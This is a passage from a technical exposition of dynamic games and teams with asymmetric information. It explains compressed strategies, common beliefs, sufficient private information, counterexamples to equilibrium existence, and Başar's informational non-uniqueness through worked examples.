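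It is still easy to write down the wrong equation, and in his 2016 talk Anastasopoulos goes through several plausible attempts that fail. The obvious one is to take the team's Bellman equation and let each agent choose its own prescription while the others' stay fixed. But the common belief is then updated as if everyone could see the agent's choice, and the agent maximises its payoff averaged over its private information instead of its payoff given what it knows. In the guessing game this gives the published rule again. Conditioning on the private information doesn't help if the belief update still depends on the whole prescription, because the agent would then pick a different prescription for each value of its private information, and the others would not know which one to use in their update.

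The equation that works holds the belief update at the predicted prescriptions $\gamma^*$. For every belief $\pi$, every agent $i$ and every value $x^i$ of its local state,

$$\gamma^{*i}(\cdot \mid x^i) \in \arg\max_{\gamma^i(\cdot \mid x^i)} \mathbb{E}\Big[u_t^i(X_t, A_t) + V_{t+1}^i\big(F(\pi, \gamma^*, A_t),\, X_{t+1}^i\big)\,\Big|\, \pi, x^i\Big],$$

where the others follow $\gamma^{*-i}$ and agent $i$ draws its action from $\gamma^i(\cdot \mid x^i)$. Agent $i$'s action affects the next belief, because everyone sees it, but a change in its rule does not. Since $\gamma^*$ appears on both sides, one has to find prescriptions that are optimal when everyone interprets actions according to those same prescriptions.

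In the guessing game, suppose $\gamma^*$ tells agent 1 to copy $X$. After agent 1 plays 1, the belief that $X$ is 1 rises to 1, so agent 1 prefers to play 1 even when $X$ is 0, and the prescription fails the test. If $\gamma^*$ instead tells agent 1 always to play 0, the belief after a 0 is 0.4. A 1 has probability zero under this prescription, and in such cases Vasal and colleagues keep the old belief, adjusted for any change in the state. The belief after a 1 is therefore also 0.4, so agent 1 has no reason to play 1 and the prescription passes. The partly revealing equilibria also pass if agent 2 guesses 1 half the time when its belief is exactly 1/2.

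The method solves the equation backwards for every possible belief, then runs forwards from the initial belief to determine what happens. It finds every equilibrium of this form that uses this update. But keeping the old belief after a surprise excludes some equilibria. When $X$ is 1 with probability 0.6, for example, it excludes the one in which agent 1 gives up some payoff to avoid suspicion, because agent 2 would still guess 1 after a 0. Ouyang and colleagues accept any consistent update, so their method keeps that equilibrium.

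Ouyang and colleagues illustrate their method with a two-period game in which two devices share a radio channel. Each device earns 1 whenever either one transmits successfully, but a device loses 2 if a new packet arrives while its last one is still waiting. Packets arrive with probability 1/2. In the last period of the equilibrium they compute, both devices send any packet they have if each is less than 2/3 likely to have one. If only one device is at least 2/3 likely to have a packet, that device sends any packet it has and the other stays silent. Suppose device 1 has a packet and device 2 has one with probability 1/2. Device 1's expected payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when device 2's estimate of the chance that device 1 has a packet reaches 2/3. Device 1 therefore benefits if device 2's estimate is at least that high.

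### Do these equilibria always exist?

Such jumps make it hard to prove that a solution exists, because the usual fixed-point theorems apply only when payoffs vary continuously with strategies. A finite game always has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but perhaps none in which the agents use only the common belief and their own current states. Ouyang and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if no agent's payoff depends on its own local state and nobody's actions affect how the local states evolve. The guessing game meets these conditions. In the equilibrium they construct, everyone ignores their private information and nobody learns anything from anyone's actions. In the guessing game, this means pooling on 0. Ouyang and colleagues conjecture that such an equilibrium also exists in their general model.

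*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) offers a proof for the model with public actions and independent private states, but the proof has a gap. It considers strategies that treat two public records alike whenever they lead to the same common belief. It requires the set of these strategies to be closed, meaning that the set contains the limit of any convergent sequence of them. But the limit can fall outside the set. Along the sequence, the beliefs after two records can converge while the actions after them stay different, so that in the limit the agents act differently at the same belief.

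Two results also cast doubt on the conjecture. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* extends the model of Ouyang and colleagues to competing teams and finds that equilibria in such compressed strategies do not always exist. It cites an earlier counterexample for a similar kind of equilibrium, in a game where individual agents have fixed private types and see each other's actions.

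Information that has no bearing on future payoffs can still be useful to agents in a game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can cooperate by threatening to punish anyone who once defected, even though the defection doesn't change the rest of the game. The common belief doesn't record the defection, so a strategy that uses only that belief can't punish it. Vasal and colleagues show that strategies of this compressed form can reproduce the expected payoffs of any set of strategies. But each agent's compressed strategy depends on everyone's original strategies, so when one agent deviates from its original strategy, several compressed strategies may change at once. An equilibrium in the original strategies may therefore no longer be an equilibrium after compression.

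## How does one framework treat both kinds of agent?

The coordinator's prescriptions usually grow as the agents' private records do, and the methods that solve games backward in time work only in special cases. Tavafoghi and colleagues treat the whole model in two papers. They first show when an agent can forget part of its private record, then use the shortened records in two dynamic programs, one for teams and one for games.

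### When can an agent forget something?

A lone agent's information state has to predict only the payoff and its own next value, but this isn't enough when there are other agents. Suppose agent 2 sees whether it is raining, and goes to a café if it is and to a park if it isn't. Agent 1 only wants to be where agent 2 is. Rain and dry weather are equally likely, and agent 1 has seen a forecast that is right 80% of the time. If agent 1 knew that agent 2 had chosen a place before seeing the weather, it could forget the forecast. But agent 2 reacts to the weather, so agent 1 finds agent 2 80% of the time if it remembers the forecast and only half the time if it doesn't.

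Tavafoghi and colleagues therefore set four conditions for what they call sufficient private information. Agent $i$ keeps part of its private record, denoted $K_t^i$. This part is a function of the agent's private and common information and may also depend on the strategies in use before period $t$. A letter without a superscript again covers all the agents.

1. Each agent can keep its record up to date from the old one and whatever it has just learned:
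$$K_t^i = \phi_t^i\big(K_{t-1}^i,\; H_t^i \setminus H_{t-1}^i;\; g_{1:t-1}\big).$$
2. Together, the kept records predict the next kept records and the next common observation as well as the full records do:
$$\mathbb{P}^{g}(k_{t+1}, z_{t+1} \mid p_t, c_t, a_t) = \mathbb{P}^{g}(k_{t+1}, z_{t+1} \mid k_t, c_t, a_t).$$
3. Each agent's kept record predicts its own payoff from any combination of actions as well as its full record does:
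$$\mathbb{E}^{g}[u_t^i(X_t, A_t) \mid p_t^i, c_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}^{g}[u_t^i(X_t, A_t) \mid k_t^i, c_t, a_t].$$
4. Each agent's kept record predicts what the others have kept as well as its full record does:
$$\mathbb{P}^{g}(k_t^{-i} \mid p_t^i, c_t) = \mathbb{P}^{g}(k_t^{-i} \mid k_t^i, c_t).$$

The last condition is necessary because an agent has to be able to form beliefs about whatever the others use to choose their actions. For example, once both agents' destinations are given, the weather doesn't affect agent 1's payoff, so agent 1 could drop the forecast without violating the condition on payoffs. But agent 2 keeps the weather, because its own payoff depends on it, and agent 1 can't predict the weather as well without the forecast.

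The conditions on payoffs and on the others' records have to hold only when everyone acts on the common information and their kept records, so neither agent can decide what to forget without considering the other. For example, agent 1 could safely forget the forecast if agent 2 also ignored the weather. The second condition includes the next common observation because that observation changes the common belief, so the agents have to agree on how likely each observation is.

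For games, Tavafoghi and colleagues state the same four conditions in the companion paper, with the shared prediction $g^*$ in place of $g$.

### What the agents keep

The common belief now covers the state and the kept records, instead of the full private records:

$$\pi_t(x, k) = \mathbb{P}^{g}(X_t = x,\, K_t = k \mid c_t).$$

A compressed strategy for agent $i$ uses only $\pi_t$ and $K_t^i$.

The reduction in possible prescriptions is largest in the model with public actions and independent local states. Agent $i$ sees all its past local states but can keep only the current one, $K_t^i = X_t^i$. Its next local state depends only on the current one and the public actions. Payoffs depend on the current states, and an agent's past local states add nothing to the public information about the others' states. If each local state has two values and each agent has two actions, an agent that keeps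 the full record has about 4.3 billion possible prescriptions in the fifth period, while one that keeps only the current state has four in any period.

By contrast, when agents share everything after a delay of $d$ periods, they generally can't discard any private information. An agent's observations and actions from the last $d$ periods may all help it estimate the state, so $K_t^i = P_t^i$. The agents compress only the common information, by replacing a growing public record with a belief about the state and the last $d$ periods.

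In the example of the plant with two controllers, the remote controller needs only its belief about the plant's current state, which it can calculate from the last state it received. The local controller needs this belief and the current state. Here Tavafoghi and colleagues use a more general version of the four conditions, which compresses private and common information together.

The framework provides no procedure for finding a good compression. Its conditions can only test a proposed one. Keeping all the information always satisfies them but compresses nothing. It is also unclear whether every problem has a compression in which the kept records take values from a fixed set instead of growing. When such a compression exists, the team's program also works for an infinite horizon with discounted payoffs, and the team can use the same rule in every period.

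One of the special cases in the companion paper shows how easy it is to guess wrong. Each agent controls its own part of the next state through a hidden action and gets a noisy observation of the whole state. The paper proposes that an agent keep only its last action and its newest observation. This fails if agent 2 picks its first action at random and then repeats it forever, because each new observation gives agent 1 more evidence about that action. If observations are right 80% of the time, one makes agent 1 80% sure of agent 2's action, and two that agree make it about 94% sure. Agent 1 predicts agent 2's record less well if it keeps only the newest observation, which violates the condition on the others' records.

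### Why an agent's own strategy drops out

Both papers use the theorem that an agent's belief about the state and the others' private information doesn't depend on its own strategy. The proof moves forward one period at a time. Suppose agent $i$ knows $h$ and takes action $a$, which its strategy picks with probability $g^i(a \mid h)$. By Bayes' rule, its belief after acting is

$$\mathbb{P}(x, p^{-i} \mid h, a) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(x, p^{-i} \mid h)\; g^i(a \mid h)}{\sum_{\hat{x}, \hat{p}^{-i}} \mathbb{P}(\hat{x}, \hat{p}^{-i} \mid h)\; g^i(a \mid h)} = \mathbb{P}(x, p^{-i} \mid h).$$

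The factor $g^i(a \mid h)$ is the same in every term, so it cancels. What the agent sees next depends on the action it took, but not on the rule it used to choose that action.

A second part of the theorem deals with private deviations. If the others use compressed strategies, their actions depend on a common belief that they update using the prediction. Agent $i$ knows how they do this, so it knows their common belief even after it has deviated. To get its own belief about the others' records, it conditions the common belief on its own record:

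$$\mathbb{P}(k_t^{-i} \mid h_t^i) = \frac{\pi_t(k_t^i, k_t^{-i})}{\sum_{\hat{k}^{-i}} \pi_t(k_t^i, \hat{k}^{-i})}.$$

As with independent local states, a deviation can mislead the others about $K_t^i$, but agent $i$ knows the actual value.

The deviating agent can treat the other agents as part of an environment with a hidden state. It then faces a single-agent problem in which $\pi_t$ and $K_t^i$ together form an information state, so it always has a best response that is also compressed.

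### Two dynamic programs

As before, $\eta_t(\pi, \gamma, z)$ is the updated common belief after prescriptions $\gamma$ and common observation $z$. A prescription now maps an agent's kept record, not its full private record, to an action. For a team, the program is

$$V_t(\pi) = \max_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[u_t\big(X_t, \gamma(K_t)\big) + V_{t+1}\big(\eta_t(\pi, \gamma, Z_{t+1})\big)\Big].$$

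This is the coordinator's equation with shorter records. It maximises over everyone's prescriptions at once, and the belief update changes with them because everyone knows which prescriptions are in use.

For a game, the update has to stay fixed while the agents choose. Start with some update rule $\psi_{t+1}$, which gives the next common belief for each current belief and common observation. For each $\pi$, the agents then play a one-period game in which each knows its own kept record. The prescriptions $\gamma^*$ form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium for players with private information, if for every agent $i$ and every $k^i$

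$$\gamma^{*i}(k^i) \in \arg\max_{a^i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[u_t^i\big(X_t, a^i, \gamma^{*-i}(K_t^{-i})\big) + V_{t+1}^i\big(\psi_{t+1}(\pi, Z_{t+1}),\, K_{t+1}\big) \,\Big|\, \pi, k^i\Big].$$

An agent may also randomise among actions that are equally good. The last step is to check that the update rule matches the equilibrium:

$$\psi_{t+1}(\pi, z) = \eta_t(\pi, \gamma^*, z) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ that can occur under } \gamma^*.$$

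If it doesn't match, the agents have misinterpreted each other, and the prescriptions and update rule are not a solution. One still has to find them together, but only one period at a time.

| | Team | Game |
|---|---|---|
| What to find for each common belief | The best set of prescriptions for everyone | Prescriptions that are best responses to each other |
| Payoff that matters | The shared payoff, averaged over all the kept records | Each agent's own payoff, given its own kept record |
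| Belief update if an agent changes its prescription | Changes too | Stays the same |
| Final check | None | The update must match the equilibrium |

A sender with its own payoff and a published strategy partly fits both columns. The belief update changes with the sender's choice of strategy, as in a team, but the receiver still maximises its own payoff.

### The programs at work

*Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) analyses a two-period game that can illustrate both programs. The state $X_1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Alice sees it and either keeps or flips its sign to give $X_2$. Keeping the sign earns $c$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1/3. Bob sees whether Alice flipped the state, but never sees the state itself, and then picks U or D. U earns 2 if $X_2=+1$, D earns 1 if $X_2=-1$, and a wrong pick earns nothing.

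In the original game, Bob has to pay Alice everything she earns. Suppose first, though, that they are a team and both want the total to be as high as possible. By the second period, Alice knows $X_1$, $X_2$ and what she did. She can keep only $X_2$, since later payoffs don't depend on how the state got there and Bob has no private information for her to predict. The common belief then comes down to one number, the probability $b$ that $X_2=+1$. In the second period the team expects

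$$V_2(b) = \max(2b,\; 1-b),$$

where the first term is for U and the second for D. With $c=0.1$, Alice's four deterministic prescriptions give:

| Prescription for Alice | $b$ if she leaves the state alone | $b$ if she flips it | Expected reward for leaving it alone | Expected payoff in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip only $-1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 2.05 |
| Flip only $+1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
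| Never flip | 0.5 | (never happens) | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Always flip | (never happens) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the best plan, Alice makes sure the final state is $+1$ and Bob picks U. Bob can forget what Alice did, because the belief is the same either way.

### What do the programs guarantee?

A solution of the team's program is a team optimum, and the team loses nothing by using compressed strategies.

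For games, Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that any solution of the program is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They use the general principle that an agent who can gain by deviating at all can gain by deviating at a single point and following the prediction afterwards. The one-period equilibria rule out exactly these deviations. The result doesn't guarantee that the program has a solution.

A solution exists if the belief update under some compression doesn't depend on anyone's strategy. This holds, for example, when the agents' actions are hidden and affect neither the state nor anyone's observations, because then nobody can signal anything. Tavafoghi and colleagues also list games in which one player sees the state exactly and only the other player influences it. But the guessing game from the previous section fits this description, and its belief update does depend on agent 1's strategy.

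Otherwise, whether an equilibrium exists depends on continuity. Tavafoghi and colleagues show that one can solve a period if the payoffs from the next period onwards vary continuously with the common belief. They require every agent to take each action with at least a small probability $\varepsilon$, so that nothing has probability zero and Bayes' rule always applies. A standard fixed-point theorem then gives an equilibrium with a matching update, and they let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. The argument always works in the last period, because there are no later payoffs. Repeating it in earlier periods requires the payoffs just found to be continuous too.

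In every zero-sum game, one can choose the one-period equilibria so that payoffs vary continuously with the players' common belief, and so every such game has a compressed equilibrium. The proof of this theorem uses the fact that the value of a zero-sum game is unique and continuous in that belief. For other games, it is only a conjecture that one can choose the equilibria this way.

### A zero-sum game without a compressed equilibrium

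Later work has refuted the conjecture and also contradicts the zero-sum theorem. Tang and colleagues prove that the original version of the flipping game, where Bob pays Alice's earnings, has no equilibrium in which Alice keeps only $X_2$ and Bob uses only the common belief about $X_2$.

If Bob thinks that $X_2=+1$ has probability $b$, his expected loss is $2b$ if he picks U and $1-b$ if he picks D, so he is indifferent only at $b=1/3$. Alice does best by keeping his belief there. She does this by leaving the state unchanged with probability 1/3 if it is $+1$ and 2/3 if it is $-1$. Bob's belief is then 1/3 whether or not she flips the state.

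Alice will randomise like this only if leaving the state alone and flipping it give her the same payoff. Let $r$ be the probability that Bob picks U after she leaves it alone, and $s$ the probability after she flips it. She is indifferent at $X_1=+1$ and at $X_1=-1$, respectively, if

$$c+2r = 1-s \qquad\text{and}\qquad c+1-r = 2s.$$

In the solution, Bob picks U with probability $r = 1/3-c$ after Alice leaves the state alone and $s = 1/3+c$ after she flips it. With $c=0.1$, these are about 23% and 43%. This is the game's only equilibrium. Bob has to treat Alice's two actions differently to offset her reward for leaving the state alone. A compressed strategy can't do this, because his belief is 1/3 in both cases. In the team, Bob never has to randomise to keep Alice indifferent, so the same compression does no harm.

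The game also shows where the proof of the zero-sum theorem fails. Alice's payoff in the second period, averaged over both values of $X_2$, is the smaller of $2b$ and $1-b$, which is continuous. But the program uses her payoff for each value of $X_2$ separately. If $b$ is just below 1/3, Bob picks U, and Alice gets 2 if $X_2=+1$ and 0 if $X_2=-1$. If $b$ is just above 1/3, Bob picks D, and she gets 0 if $X_2=+1$ and 1 if $X_2=-1$. No choice of equilibria can remove this jump, so the example also refutes the conjecture about continuity.

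Keeping more information helps only partly. If Alice also keeps $X_1$, the common belief covers both states and differs after her two actions, so Bob can respond to them differently and the equilibrium survives. The program still has no solution, because it has to work for every belief the players might start with. If $X_1$ were $+1$ with probability 0.9, Bob would have the same belief after a flip as under the original prior. The program allows only one response to each belief, but he would now have to pick U 90% of the time instead of 43%.

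According to Tang and colleagues, the no-equilibrium example in the study of competing teams also disproves the similar, earlier conjecture by Ouyang and colleagues.

Tang and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees an equilibrium exists. Each agent compresses its information by a rule that is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on anyone's strategy. The rules must let each agent use only its compressed information without losing anything, as long as the others do the same. Tang and colleagues call this mutually sufficient information and prove that every finite game that meets this condition has a Nash equilibrium in compressed strategies. Such a game also has a sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that derives beliefs off the equilibrium path from strategies in which every action has a small positive probability.

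With public actions and independent local states, for example, each agent can forget its past local states and keep only its current one and the whole public record. The record keeps growing because the agents don't replace it with a belief. When Tang and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was still an open problem whether any compression that depends on strategies, as the common belief does, could guarantee an equilibrium.

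### Hidden actions

The general model allows agents to hide their actions, but a single common belief can then leave an agent's own belief undefined after it takes an unexpected action. Suppose agent 1 secretly chooses 0 or 1, and the next state is 1 with probability 0.8 if it chose 1 and 0.1 if it chose 0. Everyone predicts that agent 1 will choose 0. If it chooses 1 instead, it should believe that the next state is 1 with probability 0.8. But the common belief gives probability zero to agent 1 having chosen 1, so conditioning that belief on agent 1's record means dividing zero by zero.

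Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023) solve this problem in *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* by calculating a separate common belief for each agent. They calculate agent $i$'s version as if agent $i$ picked each of its actions with equal probability and the others followed the prediction. In agent 1's version for the example, the probability that agent 1 chose 1 is 0.5, and the probability that it chose 1 and the next state is 1 equals $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives the correct belief, 0.8.

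The assumption of random play is false, but it does not distort an agent's belief, because that belief does not depend on the agent's own strategy. The assumption only ensures that every record the agent could produce by deviating has positive probability. All the agents can calculate all $N$ beliefs, since these depend only on common observations and the prediction. A strategy in this framework uses all $N$ beliefs and the agent's own kept record. If a common observation is impossible under one of the beliefs, that belief restarts from a uniform distribution, though other choices would work too.

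The conditions on what an agent keeps are also weaker in a game. Its record must still be enough to predict the state and the others' kept records, but the records together need not be enough to predict the next common observation. A team needs that second condition to guarantee its optimum. For games, Ouyang and colleagues aim only to find some equilibria, and they accept that compression may lose others.

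They prove that if the other agents use compressed strategies, an agent still has a best response that is compressed, so they can again work backwards one period at a time. The result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the whole game, but not necessarily a perfect Bayesian one. The method also works if the agents have no common observations. The beliefs then change only with time and the predicted strategies, like the distribution that Witsenhausen's designer tracks. Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which their method finds an equilibrium, but say equilibria of this kind may not always exist.

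## What information can be dropped or rearranged without changing the answer?

A team can forget information that doesn't affect future payoffs without lowering its best result. Players in a game may still find such information useful, because they can use it to decide when to reward or punish each other. Tavafoghi and colleagues illustrate this with a two-round game. In each round, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, then both see what happened. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

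| | Column L | Column M | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row U | 8, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Row D | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

### A threat that needs memory

When played once, the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, (U, R) and (D, M), and a third in which both players randomise, with expected payoffs (2/3, 2). The column player never picks L in equilibrium, because playing M with probability 3/4 and R with probability 1/4 gives it a higher expected payoff against either row.

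The first round doesn't affect the payoffs available in the second, and neither player has private information, so the players have nothing relevant to remember. If they ignore the first round, they will play a single-round equilibrium in each round, and the row player will get at most $2+2=4$.

Players who remember the first round can instead play (U, L) in it, then (U, R) in the second if the column player chose L and (D, M) if it didn't. The row player gets $8+2=10$ and the column player gets $3+10=13$. The column player could take 10 in the first round by choosing R, but it would then get only 2 in the second, for a total of 12. The row player has no reason to deviate, since U is its best reply to L and its own choice doesn't affect the second round. The threat is credible because (D, M) is itself an equilibrium, so this plan is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

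The threat works only because the second round has several equilibria. If it had just one, the players would play it whatever had happened in the first round, and neither could punish the other.

Whether memory helps both players depends on what they would play without it. If they would play (U, R) twice, the column player would get 20, which is more than with the threat that memory makes possible. If they would play (D, M) and then (U, R), the row player would get a total of 3 and the column player 12, so the threat makes both better off.

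A team that wants the largest sum of payoffs plays (U, R) twice, for a total of 24, and doesn't need to remember anything. More generally, if a team's strategy continues differently after two histories that leave it in the same position, one continuation is at least as good as the other, and the team could use it after both. In the game, however, using the same continuation after both histories would remove the column player's reason to choose L.

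Forgetting can remove some person-by-person optima from a team, but this does not hurt the team. In three rounds of Hi-Lo, for example, the members could plan to choose differently in the first round and then play (High, High) twice, but to play (Low, Low) twice if either departs from the plan in the first round. The plan gives them $0+2+2=4$. If the member assigned Low switches to High in the first round, the total is still $2+1+1=4$, and if the other member switches to Low instead, it falls to $1+1+1=3$. Neither gains by deviating alone, so the plan is a person-by-person optimum, although the team optimum is 6.

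### Is it reasonable to ignore the past?

Tavafoghi and colleagues argue that equilibria without such threats are more plausible when the environment changes quickly and the agents know different things. A lone decision-maker that sees only part of its environment would use only the relevant information, and in their view an agent shouldn't behave in a fundamentally different way just because the other agents have different goals.

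They also point out that threats require a complicated agreement, in which the agents settle in advance which past events matter and how to respond to each. Acting well on partial observations is already hard without this. Such agreements can also be sensitive to small changes in what each agent observes.

The last argument comes from Markov perfect equilibrium, which the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole developed for games in which everyone sees the state. Strategies in such an equilibrium depend only on the current state, so the past matters only through its effect on that state. These strategies are the simplest ones consistent with rational behaviour, and minor changes in the past have only minor effects on them.

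Researchers who study repeated games instead look for self-enforcing rewards and punishments that give players more than they would get by repeating a single-round equilibrium, typically with an infinite horizon and very patient players. For this purpose, ruling out memory can rule out the behaviour to be explained, such as firms keeping prices high because each fears a price war. The row player in the example has a good reason to propose the threat, since it could bring them 10 instead of at most 4.

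The argument about complicated agreements is also weak in this example. The second round has several equilibria, so even players without memory need to agree on one. Making that choice depend on what the column player did adds only one condition. Tavafoghi and colleagues acknowledge that later work has extended repeated-game methods to some games with a changing state and private information, though again for very patient players.

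Their point about sensitivity is stronger. The column player gains 7 in the first round by deviating and loses 8 in the second, so it would deviate if it valued second-round payoffs at less than 7/8 of first-round ones. The threat is also sensitive to noise. If the players see only a public report of whether the column player chose L, and the report is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the column player expects $13-8\varepsilon$ from complying and $12+8\varepsilon$ from playing R, so the threat works only if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/16.

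If only the row player sees the report, the threat fails for any positive $\varepsilon$. The row player expects the column player to choose L, so it will dismiss a bad report as an error. It will then expect the column player to choose R in the second round and will play U, its best reply to R, instead of punishing.

Punishment also lowers both players' payoffs, from 2 and 10 under (U, R) to 1 and 2 under (D, M), so after a deviation both would gain by agreeing to forget it. The assumption that players ignore the past therefore seems reasonable when each observes the other's actions with private noise, but much stronger when they share a clear record and can keep to their plans.

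### Which memories can a player safely lose?

Tang and colleagues ask when a game keeps all its equilibrium payoffs after the players compress their information. Mutually sufficient information guarantees only that at least one equilibrium survives. In a small example that shows this, Alice either takes 1 from Bob or leaves him alone. Bob sees what she did, then raises or lowers her payoff by 1 without changing his own.

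In one equilibrium, Alice takes the 1 from Bob and he raises her payoff anyway, so she gets 2 and he gets $-1$. In another, Bob raises her payoff only if she leaves him alone. Alice would get $1-1=0$ by taking from him, so she leaves him alone and gets 1, while Bob gets 0.

Bob's later payoff doesn't depend on what Alice did, so he can forget her action under the rules for mutually sufficient information. The first equilibrium survives. But if Bob forgets, he treats Alice the same way whatever she did, so she always takes the 1 and the second equilibrium disappears. If Alice and Bob were a team maximizing their total payoff, Bob would always raise her payoff, and forgetting wouldn't lower the total.

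Tang and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, unilaterally sufficient information. Let $h_t$ be everything that all the agents know at time $t$, and let $k_t^i$ be what agent $i$ keeps. For all strategies $g$, the probabilities must split into two factors:

$$\mathbb{P}^{g}(x_t, h_t \mid k_t^i) = F_t^{i,g^i}(h_t^i \mid k_t^i)\;\Phi_t^{i,g^{-i}}(x_t, h_t^{-i} \mid k_t^i).$$

The first factor doesn't depend on the other agents' strategies, so once agent $i$ has its kept record, the information it drops contains no further evidence about how the others have been playing. Statisticians use the same idea when they replace a data set with a sufficient statistic. The second factor means that agent $i$ can predict the state and everything the others know as well from the kept record as from the full one. Bob's compression fails because he forgets Alice's action, whose probability depends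 on her strategy.

If every agent keeps unilaterally sufficient information, the game still has all its Nash and sequential equilibrium payoffs. This is because an agent can replace the dropped information by randomizing. Suppose several cases leave an agent with the same kept record, and its strategy plays 1 in some of them and 0 in the others. If the cases where it plays 1 have probability 0.3 given that record, the agent can forget which case it is in and play 1 with probability 0.3. The other agents face the same probabilities as before. Tang and colleagues replace the strategies in this way, one agent at a time, and show that the result is still an equilibrium.

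They apply both properties to several standard models:

| Model | What each agent keeps | Does an equilibrium survive? | Do all equilibrium payoffs survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with public actions | Any common summary of past actions, or nothing | Yes | Not in general |
| Public state and public actions | The current state | Yes | Not in general |
| Common belief that doesn't depend on strategies | The common belief and all private information | Yes | Not in general |
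| Independent local states and public actions | The current local state and the whole public record | Yes | Yes |

In the last model, the agents keep the whole public record, so they can still use it to reward or punish each other.

The result also depends on the equilibrium concept. In another of Tang and colleagues' examples, Bob can take an action that raises his payoff by 0.2 and lowers Alice's by 1. Each of them then picks $-1$, 0 or 1. Bob loses 1 if their picks match. Alice gains 1 if she picks 0 or if her pick equals Bob's type, which is $-1$ or 1 and known only to him.

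To deter Bob, Alice has to make every number risky for him. But she is willing to pick $-1$ only if she is certain that Bob's type is $-1$, and 1 only if she is certain that it is 1, so no single belief makes her willing to pick all three numbers.

Now suppose Alice also has a coin, which she looks at if Bob takes the 0.2. If it shows heads, she becomes certain that his type is $-1$, and if it shows tails, that his type is 1. She picks the type she believes he has with probability 2/3, and 0 otherwise. Bob therefore expects her to pick $-1$, 0 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, so taking the 0.2 isn't worth the risk.

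The coin has nothing to do with Bob's type. But his taking the 0.2 is an off-path event. After such an event, several definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, including the one given earlier, let Alice believe anything that is possible, so her belief can differ between heads and tails. Sequential equilibrium requires her belief to be the same after both. If Alice forgets the coin, the only equilibrium payoffs that are no longer possible are those that depend on inconsistent beliefs.

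Some games may not allow a short record. If two opponents control the same system and each sees it through private noise, each may have to estimate the state, the other's estimate, the other's estimate of its own estimate, and so on. *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2025) studies linear games of this kind with quadratic costs and concludes that equilibrium strategies generally appear to be infinite-dimensional. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) develops an algorithm that computes beliefs and equilibrium strategies together for games with a finite horizon.

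### When a player sees what it could have worked out

Redundant information can also create equilibria. Three publications in 1971 claimed that games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs have only linear Nash equilibria. Başar refuted this in 1974 with a two-stage example:

$$x_1 = x_0 + u_0 + v_0, \qquad x_2 = x_1 + u_1.$$

Player 1 chooses $u_0$ and later $u_1$, and player 2 chooses only $v_0$. Both see $x_0$ at the start, and player 1 also sees $x_1$ before it chooses $u_1$. They want to minimise these costs:

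$$\text{player 1: } x_2^2+u_1^2+u_0^2, \qquad \text{player 2: } x_2^2+v_0^2+\beta u_1^2.$$

Nothing here is random, so if both players follow the prediction, player 1 can calculate $x_1$ from $x_0$ before seeing it. Call the predicted value $\hat{x}_1$. Player 1's best final action is then $-\hat{x}_1/2$, which splits the remaining distance equally between $u_1$ and $x_2$. But it can also plan how to react if $x_1$ turns out differently. Suppose its rule is

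$$u_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\hat{x}_1 + s\,(x_1-\hat{x}_1),$$

where $s$ is the slope of $u_1$ in $x_1$. The second term is zero if everyone follows the prediction, so player 1 pays the same cost whatever $s$ is. The slope matters to player 2, because it determines what happens if player 2 deviates.

We find the equilibria by starting with player 1, whose remaining cost after the best final action is $x_1^2/2$. In the first stage it therefore minimises $u_0^2+x_1^2/2$, which gives $u_0=-x_1/2$.

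If player 2 raises $v_0$ by a small amount, $x_1$ rises by the same amount, $u_1$ by $s$ times as much and $x_2$ by $1+s$ times as much. At player 2's best choice these effects on its cost cancel:

$$(1+s)\,x_2 + v_0 + \beta s\,u_1 = 0.$$

In equilibrium $x_2=x_1/2$ and $u_1=-x_1/2$, so

$$v_0 = -\frac{x_1}{2}\big(1+s(1-\beta)\big).$$

Player 2's cost is a convex quadratic function of $v_0$, so this is its best response. Putting both first-stage actions into $x_1=x_0+u_0+v_0$ gives

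$$x_1 = \frac{x_0}{2+s(1-\beta)/2}.$$

If $\beta$ is not 1, every slope leads to a different equilibrium, except for the one slope that makes the denominator zero. With $\beta=0$ and $x_0=1$, for example:

| Slope $s$ | $x_1$ | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1/2$ | 0.571 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.278 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.5 |

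Player 1 can use a large positive slope as a threat. If $s=2$ and player 2 leaves $x_1$ above its predicted value by 0.1, player 1 will raise $u_1$ by 0.2, and the final state will be 0.3 higher. Player 2 avoids this by moving the state closer to zero itself. As $s$ grows, player 1's cost approaches zero and player 2 moves the state almost all the way to zero alone.

This threat is usually not credible, unlike the one in the two-round game. Once $x_1$ has the wrong value, player 1 still minimizes its own cost by choosing $-x_1/2$. Only the equilibrium with $s=-1/2$ is optimal at every point of the game. But if player 1 could publicly commit to its rule, the threat would not have to be credible, and player 1 would want a very large slope.

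Başar's own rules include a term in $x_1^2$, so the slope varies with the starting state and the equilibrium strategies are nonlinear in $x_0$. He calls the phenomenon informational non-uniqueness and wrote in 1974 that it was "a serious threat to the validity of the existing results" in game theory.

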